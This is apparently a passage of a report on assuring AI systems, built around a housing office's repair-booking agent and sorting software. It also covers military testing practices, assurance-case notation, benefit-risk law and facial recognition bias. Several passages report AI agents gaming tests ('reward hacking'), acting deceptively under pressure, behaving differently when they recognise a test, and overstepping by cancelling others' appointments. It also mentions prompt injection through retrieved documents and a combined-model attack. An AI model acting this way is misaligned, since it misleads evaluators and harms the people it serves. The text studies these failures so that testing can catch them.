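To book a repair, the housing office's agent might have to read a message, find the tenant's record, choose a contractor, compare calendars and send a confirmation. Suppose this takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If every mistake ruins the booking and mistakes are independent, it will complete about 36% of bookings correctly (0.95²⁰). To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

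Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If this one corrected half of them, it would complete about 60% of bookings. But one mistake can also lead to others. An agent that opens the wrong tenant's record in step two may carry out the other 19 steps perfectly and still send a plumber to the wrong flat. The office should therefore test whole bookings instead of multiplying success rates for single steps.

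The test also has to cover how the agent reached the result. The right plumber may arrive at the right time because the agent cancelled somebody else's appointment. That would still count as a success under a threshold for correct bookings, so the office needs a record of every action and separate limits on what the agent may do to make a booking.

Two 2026 studies of agent teams, cited by Richard and colleagues, found that the software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. Suppose an agent gets 95% of test bookings right with tools and instructions that the supplier has adapted to it, but only 70% with the office's own. If the threshold were 90%, the same model would pass with the supplier's set-up and fail with the office's. A buyer therefore needs the score for the set-up it will use, including the same tools, instructions and memory.

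An agent can also reach a high score by cheating, for example by changing the test so that its faulty program passes. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* asks testers to look for this, which it calls "reward hacking". In tests that Richard and colleagues cite, many leading models broke rules or acted deceptively under pressure. Testers therefore have to check successes as well as failures. If an agent appears to succeed in 95% of runs but cheated in 8% of all runs to do so, its real success rate is 87%.

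### The review of 240 military testing practices

Richard and colleagues examined how well established testing methods suit AI agents in military command and control, where the agents might track forces or propose plans. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the methods, all of which hold less well for agents.

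| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into types and test a few examples of each. | Agents put together new actions as they work. |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive. | Agents choose their own sources, and a retrieved document may contain hidden instructions. |
| The system's tools and connections are fixed. | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after approval. |
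| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour. | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials. |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change. | Stored memories change behaviour without a software update. |
| The objective stays the same. | Agents may reorder priorities as circumstances change. |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. | Agents in a team respond to one another's unpredictable messages. |
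| A person can understand the system and step in. | Agents may act too quickly, or in too many places, for one person to follow. |

One of their scenarios illustrates the first assumption. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classifies both as "reassign a unit" might test only the harmless move.

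Testing a system's parts separately can be just as misleading. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which the review cites, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

The review's main conclusion is that test results cannot support a broad claim that an agent system will behave acceptably. It proposes ten narrower claims instead.

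| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for one stated role and setting. | Scenarios drawn from a written description of that setting | A battlefield is hard to describe in advance. |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks right. | Checks on each recorded step | Checking is slow, and AI graders are unreliable. |
| Rules stop forbidden high-consequence actions before they happen. | A separate program that blocks them | Broad goals are too vague to turn into rules. |
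| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation. | Repeated runs, then monitoring | A good average can hide local failures. |
| Testers can find the source of a change and judge whether it is justified. | Logs, replays and tests with altered memories | Logs show what was involved, which may not be the cause. |
| Corrections reach every affected part of the system in time. | Tests that trace and reverse decisions based on bad information | Damage can spread before every copy is corrected. |
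| Confidence in single agents holds for the team, within measured limits. | Tests of the whole team in different arrangements | Results cover only the scenarios tried. |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents. | Deliberately distorted messages | Nobody can try every wording. |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and follow how it spreads. | Planted faults | Plausible but false messages can get past the checks. |
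| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team. | Measures of gradual change in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm levels. |

Richard and colleagues think four kinds of evidence are the most promising if the methods mature: limits on the agent's role, checks on whole sequences of steps, rules enforced while the agent runs, and measurements of normal variation between runs. Many of the methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. Rules that block actions are probably the closest to being usable, because a tester can check whether a forbidden action goes through.

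None of the ten claims establishes that a person can supervise the agent effectively. The review leaves that question for later work because answering it requires studying the people as well as the system. This is a large gap, since armed forces often cite human oversight as a reason to accept the remaining risk.

The review analysed documents and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The review's findings are therefore better evidence of weaknesses in published methods than of how often military agents would fail.

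### When a model recognises the test

Leading models increasingly show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. A model's written reasoning can be incomplete, so testers can't rely on it to show whether the model has recognised a test.

A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose an agent takes improper actions in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be 2.8%, and the agent will pass a 5% limit. In real use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, the rate could be 10%. Running more tests would measure the 2.8% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in real use.

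Test recognition is a bigger problem for tests of restraint than for tests of ability. An agent that sometimes opens private records can leave them alone when it recognises a test, but recognising a test won't enable an agent to compare two calendars if it otherwise can't.

### Better evidence for chatbots and agents

Realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The housing office could use real past messages, with names removed, and a working copy of its booking system. It could then repeat some tests with obvious signs that they are tests. If the model takes fewer improper actions in the repeats, the realistic results are also suspect, because it may have recognised some of those tests too. If its behaviour does not change, that is only mildly reassuring, because it may have recognised both versions.

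The office could also limit the agent to plumbing jobs under £200 with three approved firms and have it pass everything else to staff, rather than try to show that it handles repairs safely. An ordinary program would enforce the price limit and the list of firms. Testers could check that program at its boundaries, as they would check the rule for a benefit, without having to estimate how often the model might overspend. The agent could still send a plumber on the wrong day, so bookings would need their own threshold, with each test booking run several times. But staff would keep much of the work the office wanted to hand over.

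A staged release provides evidence that can come only from real use. The agent could begin by proposing bookings while staff make their own, then make bookings that staff approve, and finally handle a small share alone. The office should set the conditions for each move in advance. For example, it might require 299 bookings in a row without a serious error. That would give 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 1%, if the agent stays the same and the bookings are independent.

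Staff approval is weak evidence if people approve everything out of habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. The office could also insert a few deliberately wrong bookings and see whether staff stop them before a plumber sets out.

Testing an agent in real use is much less artificial, but its mistakes then affect tenants. Starting with the easiest jobs, such as dripping taps, is therefore reasonable for safety, but 299 successful bookings for dripping taps would be little evidence of how the agent handles a flooded flat.

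## Connecting benefits, risks and mitigations to evidence

Suppose the housing office's sorting software passes its main test, so the office can be 95% confident that the software misses no more than 8% of urgent messages. The office has also counted false alarms, checked the results for tenants who write little English and timed the software on a busy day. The office still doesn't know whether tenants will be safe, because none of these results covers what staff will do with the software's marks, whether the repair teams will cope or what will happen when the software breaks down. Someone has to match each danger to a result, find the dangers that have none, and judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

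### From separate tests to one accepted case

Kapusta and colleagues call this work the "establish assurance" phase. All of it supports one top-level claim, that the system will do its job within its scope, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use. The office needs evidence that real messages resemble the test messages, that the software brings a benefit, and that the office has found the hazards and reduced them far enough. It also needs a plan for later versions, because tests before deployment can't cover them.

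The phase has seven steps:

1. Plan an assessment, including its purpose, scope and methods.
2. Carry it out and record what happens.
3. Analyse the results for gaps, faults and risks.
4. Choose improvements that are feasible and worthwhile, and make them.
5. Verify that each improvement is in place, and validate that it solves the problem.
6. Have the right stakeholders review the assurance case.
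7. Obtain their acceptance of it, or go round again.

Early rounds are mostly exploratory, and later ones test the system in realistic conditions. Step 5 combines verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. If the supplier adds the fixed rule for the word "gas", the office can verify that the rule is in the release it will receive. To validate the rule, the office has to show that fewer gas leaks end up in the routine queue.

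Kapusta and colleagues let developers choose their risk assessment method. Two developers could therefore complete all seven steps and still rate the same danger very differently, so the reasons behind each rating matter more than completing the steps.

### Tracing a hazard to its evidence

Kapusta and colleagues adapt their terms from the US military's safety standard. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is an event that causes harm, and risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For the housing office, an urgent message about a broken stair is a hazard if it is in the routine queue, and a mishap occurs if somebody falls on the stair.

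The sorting test measures how often the hazard occurs, which is up to 80 times among the year's 1,000 urgent messages. It doesn't measure injuries. If one missed message in 20 leads to an injury, as in the earlier example, the software would cause about four injuries a year. That is fewer than the five that staff mistakes cause now, but twice what the board will tolerate. The figure of one in 20 needs its own evidence, perhaps from accident records.

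The office can record the whole chain for each hazard.

| Hazard | Risk before mitigation, with its evidence | Mitigation | Evidence that the mitigation works | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent message waits in the routine queue. | Up to 80 a year (sorting test), causing about four injuries (accident records) | Staff reread routine messages the same day. | A test of staff and software together | Two injuries a year if staff catch half the misses |
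| The software overlooks a gas leak. | Possibly fatal. With 20 gas messages a year, the office can't measure the rate well. | A fixed rule sends messages containing "gas" to a person. | Tests of the rule, and a search of old reports for leaks described in other words | Leaks that tenants describe without the word |
| False alarms fill the same-day queue. | About 1,900 a year (sorting test) | An extra repair team works in cold weeks. | A rehearsal using last winter's busiest week | Delays in a week worse than that one |
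| The software breaks down. | A few days a year (supplier's records) | Staff sort messages by hand. | An unannounced drill | More mistakes from staff who are out of practice |

Teams probably leave the fourth column empty more often than any other. They may write "staff will review" next to a hazard and change its probability from "likely" to "unlikely", although nobody has watched staff do the reviewing. The Digital Transformation Agency defines residual risk as the risk that remains after an organisation has implemented its new safeguards, so a review that staff have not started doing has not yet reduced the risk.

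### When staff check the software

If the software misses a share *m* of urgent messages and staff catch a share *r* of those misses, the share still missed is *m* × (1 − *r*). With *m* at 8%, that share depends almost entirely on how well staff review the messages.

| Share of the software's misses that staff catch | Urgent messages still missed | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 0.4 |
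| 50% | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 2 |
| 10% | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 3.6 |

The top row may be too optimistic, even though staff catch 90% of urgent messages when they work without software. The urgent messages that the software misses will probably be hard for staff to spot too, and staff will see them so rarely that it will be hard to stay alert. The software would mark about 17,180 messages a year as routine, and only 80 of those, or one in 215, would be urgent. Staff now find one urgent message in every 20 they read.

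Reviewers may also defer to the software because it has already given an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The rate for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

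Sorting repair messages is a different task, so the office can't assume the same percentages. The direction of the result is still worrying, because the wrong suggestions appeared often enough to give an attentive reader plenty of chances to grow suspicious, while the housing staff would see a wrong "routine" mark only once in 215 messages.

The office therefore has to test the staff and the software together. In a test with 304 urgent messages, software that passes has missed at most 16. If reviewers caught eight of those 16, the 95% interval for their catch rate would be 28% to 72%, so between 22 and 58 urgent messages a year would still be missed after review. If reviewers really catch 65% of the messages the software misses, the office would need about 92 such messages to show that they catch at least half. To find that many, it would have to run the software on more than a year of old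 messages.

Mixing 92 missed messages into the queue at their natural rate would take nearly 20,000 messages. The office could instead insert one in every 50 and need only 4,600, but reviewers who find urgent messages that often will probably pay more attention than they would in an ordinary week. The test would then somewhat overstate how well they normally do, so a bad result would be stronger evidence than a good one. The office could also hide the software's marks from half the reviewers. If those reviewers caught many more of the planted messages than the others did, that would suggest the marks were causing reviewers to miss some.

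### Two notations for an assurance case

An assurance case sets out how all this evidence supports the top-level claim. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers began requiring an explicit safety argument in the 1970s and started diagramming its structure in the 1990s. Two notations from that time are still common.

A claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) diagram has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and arguments that explain each step between them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has the same tree shape but calls a claim a "goal", an argument a "strategy" and evidence a "solution". GSN also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond that marks an unfinished branch. Either notation can make a poor argument look tidy, so the choice between them matters much less than whether the reasoning is sound.

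Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. Even if the office shows that it has controlled all four hazards in its table, it can't deduce that the service is safe, because there could be a fifth hazard. It also needs what they call a side claim, that the list is complete, and evidence for that claim. No workshop can prove such a list complete, but stating the claim at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

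### From hazard to test in AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) connects hazards to tests in more detail. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers draw part of the safety argument in GSN by filling in a ready-made pattern.

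One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The requirement becomes more specific at each level:

- **System:** From 50 metres away, the detector must identify people on or near the crossing in their correct positions.
- **Model:** It must place people within five pixels of their true position in the image and detect them with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across the expected range of lighting.
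- **Data:** The images must come from a camera mounted like the car's, in sunlight, under cloud and at night, and everyone who labels them must mark a pedestrian's position in the same way.
- **Evidence:** The developer tests the model on verification data kept separate from the data used in development.

A reviewer can follow this chain in either direction to find out why any given image is in the test or which test covers any given hazard. The hardest link to defend is the one between the system and the model. For example, the illustrative figure of 0.93 could allow the model to miss seven people in 100. A developer could point to the many photographs the car takes of each person as it approaches, but these help only if the model doesn't miss the same person in every frame, as it might with someone in a dark coat.

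Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the machine learning component. They take the level of acceptable risk from the wider safety process, and they state their assumption that the component's safety requirements are right. A developer could therefore build a flawless AMLAS case on a bad requirement. They also tell developers setting the component's requirements to consider people's role in checking the software, including their tendency to over-rely on it. For the housing office, this means not accepting weaker software because of a human review that the office hasn't tested.

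The method takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, reports that the process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence. That is reasonable for a car's brakes, but a housing office can apply the same reasoning in a much shorter case.

### A short case for the housing software

The office's top-level claim might be that the sorting service improves on current sorting without unacceptable risk to tenants. The service includes both the software and the staff who reread the messages it sorts as routine. The office could divide this claim into six narrower ones.

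| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses at most 8% of urgent messages. | Sorting test on 304 urgent messages | The lower confidence bound for sensitivity is above 92%, and the messages come from the office's own tenants. |
| Staff catch at least half of those misses. | Joint test with planted messages | Staff worked at normal speed and didn't know which messages the office had planted. |
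| Tenants who write little English get service at least as good as now. | Separate results from both tests | The results cover the whole service, so they would reveal reviewers who overlook the same messages as the software. |
| The repair teams can handle the flags. | Rehearsal of last winter's busiest week | The rehearsal used the real rota and the software's measured false alarm rate. |
| The list of hazards is complete enough. | Workshops with tenants and repair staff, and five years of complaints | People who see different parts of the service looked for hazards separately. |
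| The service brings a worthwhile benefit. | Trial in the office, compared with an option without AI | The comparison used the same staff and the same kinds of message. |

If the first two claims are both true, the miss rate is at most 4%, which meets the board's limit of two injuries a year. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the software's misses, the case fails, no matter how well the software did in its own test.

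The doubts about each claim also add up, so a long case can be much weaker than any single claim in it. If the office is 95% confident in each of those two claims, it can be at least 90% confident that both are true. If the case depends on ten such claims, that minimum falls to 50%, or about 60% if the claims are independent.

### Benefits need evidence too

Several trials of AI tutors in 2026 show that a tool's benefit can't be assumed, though suppliers often present it as obvious in their brochures and leave the office to investigate the risks. The trial results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

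Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) followed 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, in lessons their own teachers designed and led. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote the exams and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor.

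The 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small. Students who started out stronger also gained more. The reported trend implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. The average gain is therefore little evidence of a benefit for a school's weakest students.

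Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied students who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. The students practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor one click away. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same platform without the tutor. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the typical student contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme seems to have helped, but the trial provides little evidence that the AI tutor contributed.

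*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports an experiment at a large US university that randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without access to an AI tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. The estimate across all courses was a loss of 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

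There are reasons to doubt this result. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If it harmed only those students, each would have lost around 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), which is hard to believe. Access may have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is a real risk with only 30 instructors. Also, by the end of the term, only two instructors had the tool set to guide students instead of simply answering them. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, but it gives universities no reason to expect benefits from merely switching a tutor on.

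A larger trial had the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level. Students who answered a survey were 16 times as likely to say the AI had improved their experience as to say it had worsened it. Yet satisfaction in the official course evaluations did not rise. An organisation that relied on the survey alone would overestimate the AI's effect on student satisfaction.

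The tools, students and measures differed too much for anyone to rank these four programmes. A university can't use the Sierra Leone result as evidence for its own benefit claim unless it can explain why its students and lessons are similar enough to those in Sierra Leone.

The Tennessee trial also suggests a comparison for the housing office, which had listed a second reader as an alternative to AI. Staff now miss 100 urgent messages. If a colleague reread the routine queue and caught half of those urgent messages, 50 would remain. The software with one human reader would miss 40, only ten fewer. Most of its benefit over a second reader would come from saving time. At a minute a message, two readers would need about 636 hours a year, while one person rereading the software's routine messages would need 286.

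That advantage depends on the same untested assumption about reviewers. If they defer to the software and catch only a tenth of its misses, 72 urgent messages will remain, and the second reader will be safer.

### Weighing benefit against risk

Once the office has evidence of the benefits and risks, it has to compare them. Under US rules, a medical device counts as safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks under the stated conditions of use. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, how severe and frequent the harms are, what other treatments exist and how uncertain the evidence is. A patient with no alternative may reasonably accept a device that would be a poor choice for someone with other options.

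But a favourable balance doesn't show that the developer has done enough. The housing software alone would miss 80 urgent messages where staff miss 100, so tenants would be better off overall. The developer would still be wrong to skip a cheap review that could halve the number missed.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

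Suppose staff time costs £20 an hour and the board values preventing an injury at £4,000. Rereading the routine queue costs about £5,700 a year. If each reader catches half of what is left, the sums are:

| Reading of the routine queue | Injuries prevented | Value | Cost compared with value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 2 | £8,000 | 0.7 times |
| A second reader | 1 | £4,000 | 1.4 times |
| A third reader | 0.5 | £2,000 | 2.9 times |

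An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify only one reader. Under ALARP, the office should probably pay for a second, because a cost of 1.4 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The case for a third is debatable. No statute sets the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested factors between 2 and 10, depending on the risk, for the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. In practice, later readers would probably find less, because the remaining messages are the hardest to spot.

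Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* reads the Act the same way. On this reading, prohibited uses correspond to intolerable risks, while providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. This is sensible, but the Act doesn't use the "grossly disproportionate" test. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which a regulator could interpret more strictly because it doesn't mention cost.

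Teichmann also notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The office can count injuries, but it can't easily say how many fewer wrongly delayed repairs would make up for treating one group of tenants worse. This is another reason to keep the separate minimum for that group.

Leading AI companies are vague about how much risk they would tolerate, even for physical harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its mitigations. Outsiders then have no stated limit against which to judge whether those mitigations are strong enough. The scores cover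 only written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse. A later section covers who should accept the remaining risk.

### When the conclusion comes first

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go into use, so they look for evidence that it should. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which engineers completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

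Charles Haddon-Cave's independent *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had been the best chance to discover the design flaws behind the fire. Those involved wasted that chance because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. They left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", so that people would start by looking for danger instead of trying to demonstrate safety.

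A new name alone is unlikely to change much. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a more practical remedy, making the search for counter-evidence part of the case. They call a reason to doubt the argument a "defeater" and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log showing that reviewers open only a third of the routine messages. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the claim may still be true, such as the possibility that the joint test used volunteers in a quiet week.

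The team records each defeater and then shows that it is mistaken, changes the system or the case to deal with it, or consciously accepts it as a remaining doubt. A second team can also write a "countercase", which argues that the system is not acceptable and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that can tell a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(*e* | *c*), with how likely it would be if the claim were false, P(*e* | not *c*):

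weight = [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

A weight near 1 means strong support, zero means none, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim. Suppose the housing office wants to know whether reviewers catch half of the software's misses or only a tenth. Its manager offers signed statements that the reviewers read every message. Perhaps 95% of diligent reviewers would sign, and 90% of careless ones. The weight is (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03, so the statements give almost no support to the claim that reviewers catch half of the misses.

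If the office plants 20 missed messages instead, reviewers who catch half will find at least eight about 87% of the time. Reviewers who catch a tenth will find that many about once in 2,400 tests. Finding eight or more therefore has a weight very close to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend exact numbers here, and rough judgements of "low" or "high" would be enough to reject the signed statements.

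Scoring the whole case is harder. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports how many of the known defeaters a team has resolved. But resolving 19 out of 20 could be excellent or disastrous, depending on the one that remains, and a team can improve its score by listing objections that are easy to resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 ways to calculate confidence in a case, all of which could produce implausible results. Their own approach also needs someone to choose a pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies their approach to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and leaves that choice to practitioners, who have to consider the system and its risks.

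When they published *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby had used its ideas in training and research projects but had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are. The approach is still clearly better than collecting only favourable evidence, if the people searching for defeaters want to find them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) mentions two workshops where UK defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters together. The housing office could do something similar at little cost by inviting a tenants' group and a sceptical repair worker and giving them the logs as well as the finished case.

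## Showing that a use is lawful

The housing office can now argue that its sorting service helps tenants without unacceptable risk, but it still has to show that the law allows the service. Accurate, safe software can still be unlawful to use, perhaps because the organisation has no power to collect the data or because people have no way to challenge the result.

### Legal questions a test can answer

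Live facial recognition raises both kinds of question. Software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alerts officers to possible matches.

| Legal question | What a test can contribute | What remains a legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system discriminate? | Error rates for each group | Whether a difference is unlawful or has a good enough reason |
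| Is it accurate and secure enough? | Error rates and attempted break-ins | What level the law requires |
| Do the police have the power to use it? | Nothing | Whether laws and published policies give a clear enough basis |
| Is it necessary? | How many wanted people it finds, compared with other methods | Whether the aim justifies using it at all |
| Is it proportionate? | How many people it scans and how many officers wrongly stop | Whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion |
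| Can people challenge a mistake? | Whether a trial complaint reaches someone who can put things right | Whether that remedy is good enough |

British courts divide proportionality into four questions, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013): whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the effect on people's rights. Trials can help answer the second and third. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, add that assurance can supply the information about data and outputs that lawyers need to judge how intrusive a system is. The fourth question can't be answered with an error rate, because even a camera that never made a mistake would scan thousands of people who are not suspected of anything.

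### From a legal duty to a checkable claim

The EU's AI Act contains many duties that are too broad to check directly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, then 48 sub-requirements, then 66 activities that an assessor can carry out. Each activity is either a "control", which examines procedures and documents, or a "test", which measures behavior. For example, the duty of human oversight leads to a sub-requirement for a "human in the loop", and then to a control confirming that an operator can take over at any time during operation.

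Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven for human oversight are controls, including the one on whether operators can supervise the system. A control is a poor fit for that question, because an assessor can't learn from a procedure whether the housing office's staff would notice a misplaced message.

Even the tests have no pass marks. One asks the assessor to verify that someone has applied fairness measures across protected groups. A provider could apply them, find a huge gap and still satisfy the wording. To get a claim that can fail, somebody has to add a number and the conditions:

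1. **Duty:** the system must not discriminate.
2. **Sub-requirement:** the algorithm must be fair.
3. **Activity:** measure errors for each protected group.
4. **Claim:** with the watchlist and settings in use, the software wrongly flags no more than one in 10,000 people from any group.
5. **Evidence:** a test with enough people from each group to show this.

The mapping stops at the third step. The figure in the fourth is invented, and a real one would need the same kind of justification as any acceptance threshold.

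Buscemi and colleagues test their mapping on software that detects cyberattacks in vehicles made by Scania, the Swedish manufacturer. For the control on taking over during operation, the entry records that engineers and operators can override the software's decisions and relabel data "during development". A careful assessor would reject that as evidence about a lorry on the road. Several other entries are instructions for work not yet done. The mapping is still useful for finding such gaps, and Buscemi and colleagues don't present it as exhaustive or as the only reading of the law.

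### What impact assessments must contain

Two European laws require organisations to write down some of this reasoning before they start.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Article 27 of the AI Act |
| Who writes it | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, for most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system |
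| Description | What the organisation will do with the data, and why | The process the system will serve, for how long and how often |
| People and risks | Risks to the rights of the people whose data it uses | The groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face |
| Justification | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | No separate entry |
| Safeguards | Measures that reduce the risks, protect the data and demonstrate compliance | Human oversight, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints |

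Test results belong mainly in the rows on risks and safeguards. The fundamental rights assessment has no entry for necessity, so a deployer could complete it without explaining why it needs AI at all. The data protection assessment does cover necessity when the system uses personal data, as most such systems do. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it begins processing the data.

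UK police forces follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 when they process data to fight crime. Under that part, a data protection assessment must describe the processing, its risks and the safeguards. The proportionality test comes mostly from human rights law, so a force that misunderstands that law can also get its data protection assessment wrong, as a force in Wales did.

### The Bridges ruling

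Ed Bridges took South Wales Police to court because its cameras had probably scanned his face once in 2017 and again in 2018. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found three breaches of the law. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Its data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the scanning didn't infringe the right to private life. The force had also not done enough to meet the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

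The force lost on equality because it had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent checks, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The judges understood the supplier's commercial reason for keeping details of its training data secret, but the force couldn't pass its duty to a supplier. The force also pointed out that a person checked every match before officers acted, but the judges replied that people make mistakes too, particularly in identifying faces.

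The force couldn't calculate an error rate for any group from its own records. They showed who had set off alerts, but the system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately, so nobody knew how many people from each group had walked past. The force needed to test the system with people whose details it knew.

### The test of live cameras

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran such a test in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how recruits walked through the crowds at five real police deployments. The NPL later ran the saved video through the same software, NEC's NeoFace, with two watchlists. One included the recruits, to measure how often the software recognised them. The other held 178,000 police photographs of other people, to measure how often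 the software wrongly matched a recruit to one of them.

NeoFace gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches the match threshold. This is a setting in the software, like the cut-off for urgent messages, and not a pass mark for the system. With the default settings for detecting faces, the results were:

| Match threshold | Recruits recognised when on the watchlist | Asian recruits wrongly matched | Black recruits wrongly matched | White recruits wrongly matched |
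|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find nine more of every 100 wanted people who walk past. But Black recruits, who made 29% of the walks, were two-thirds of those wrongly matched at 0.56. White recruits, who made 45% of the walks, were one in 11 of those wrongly matched.

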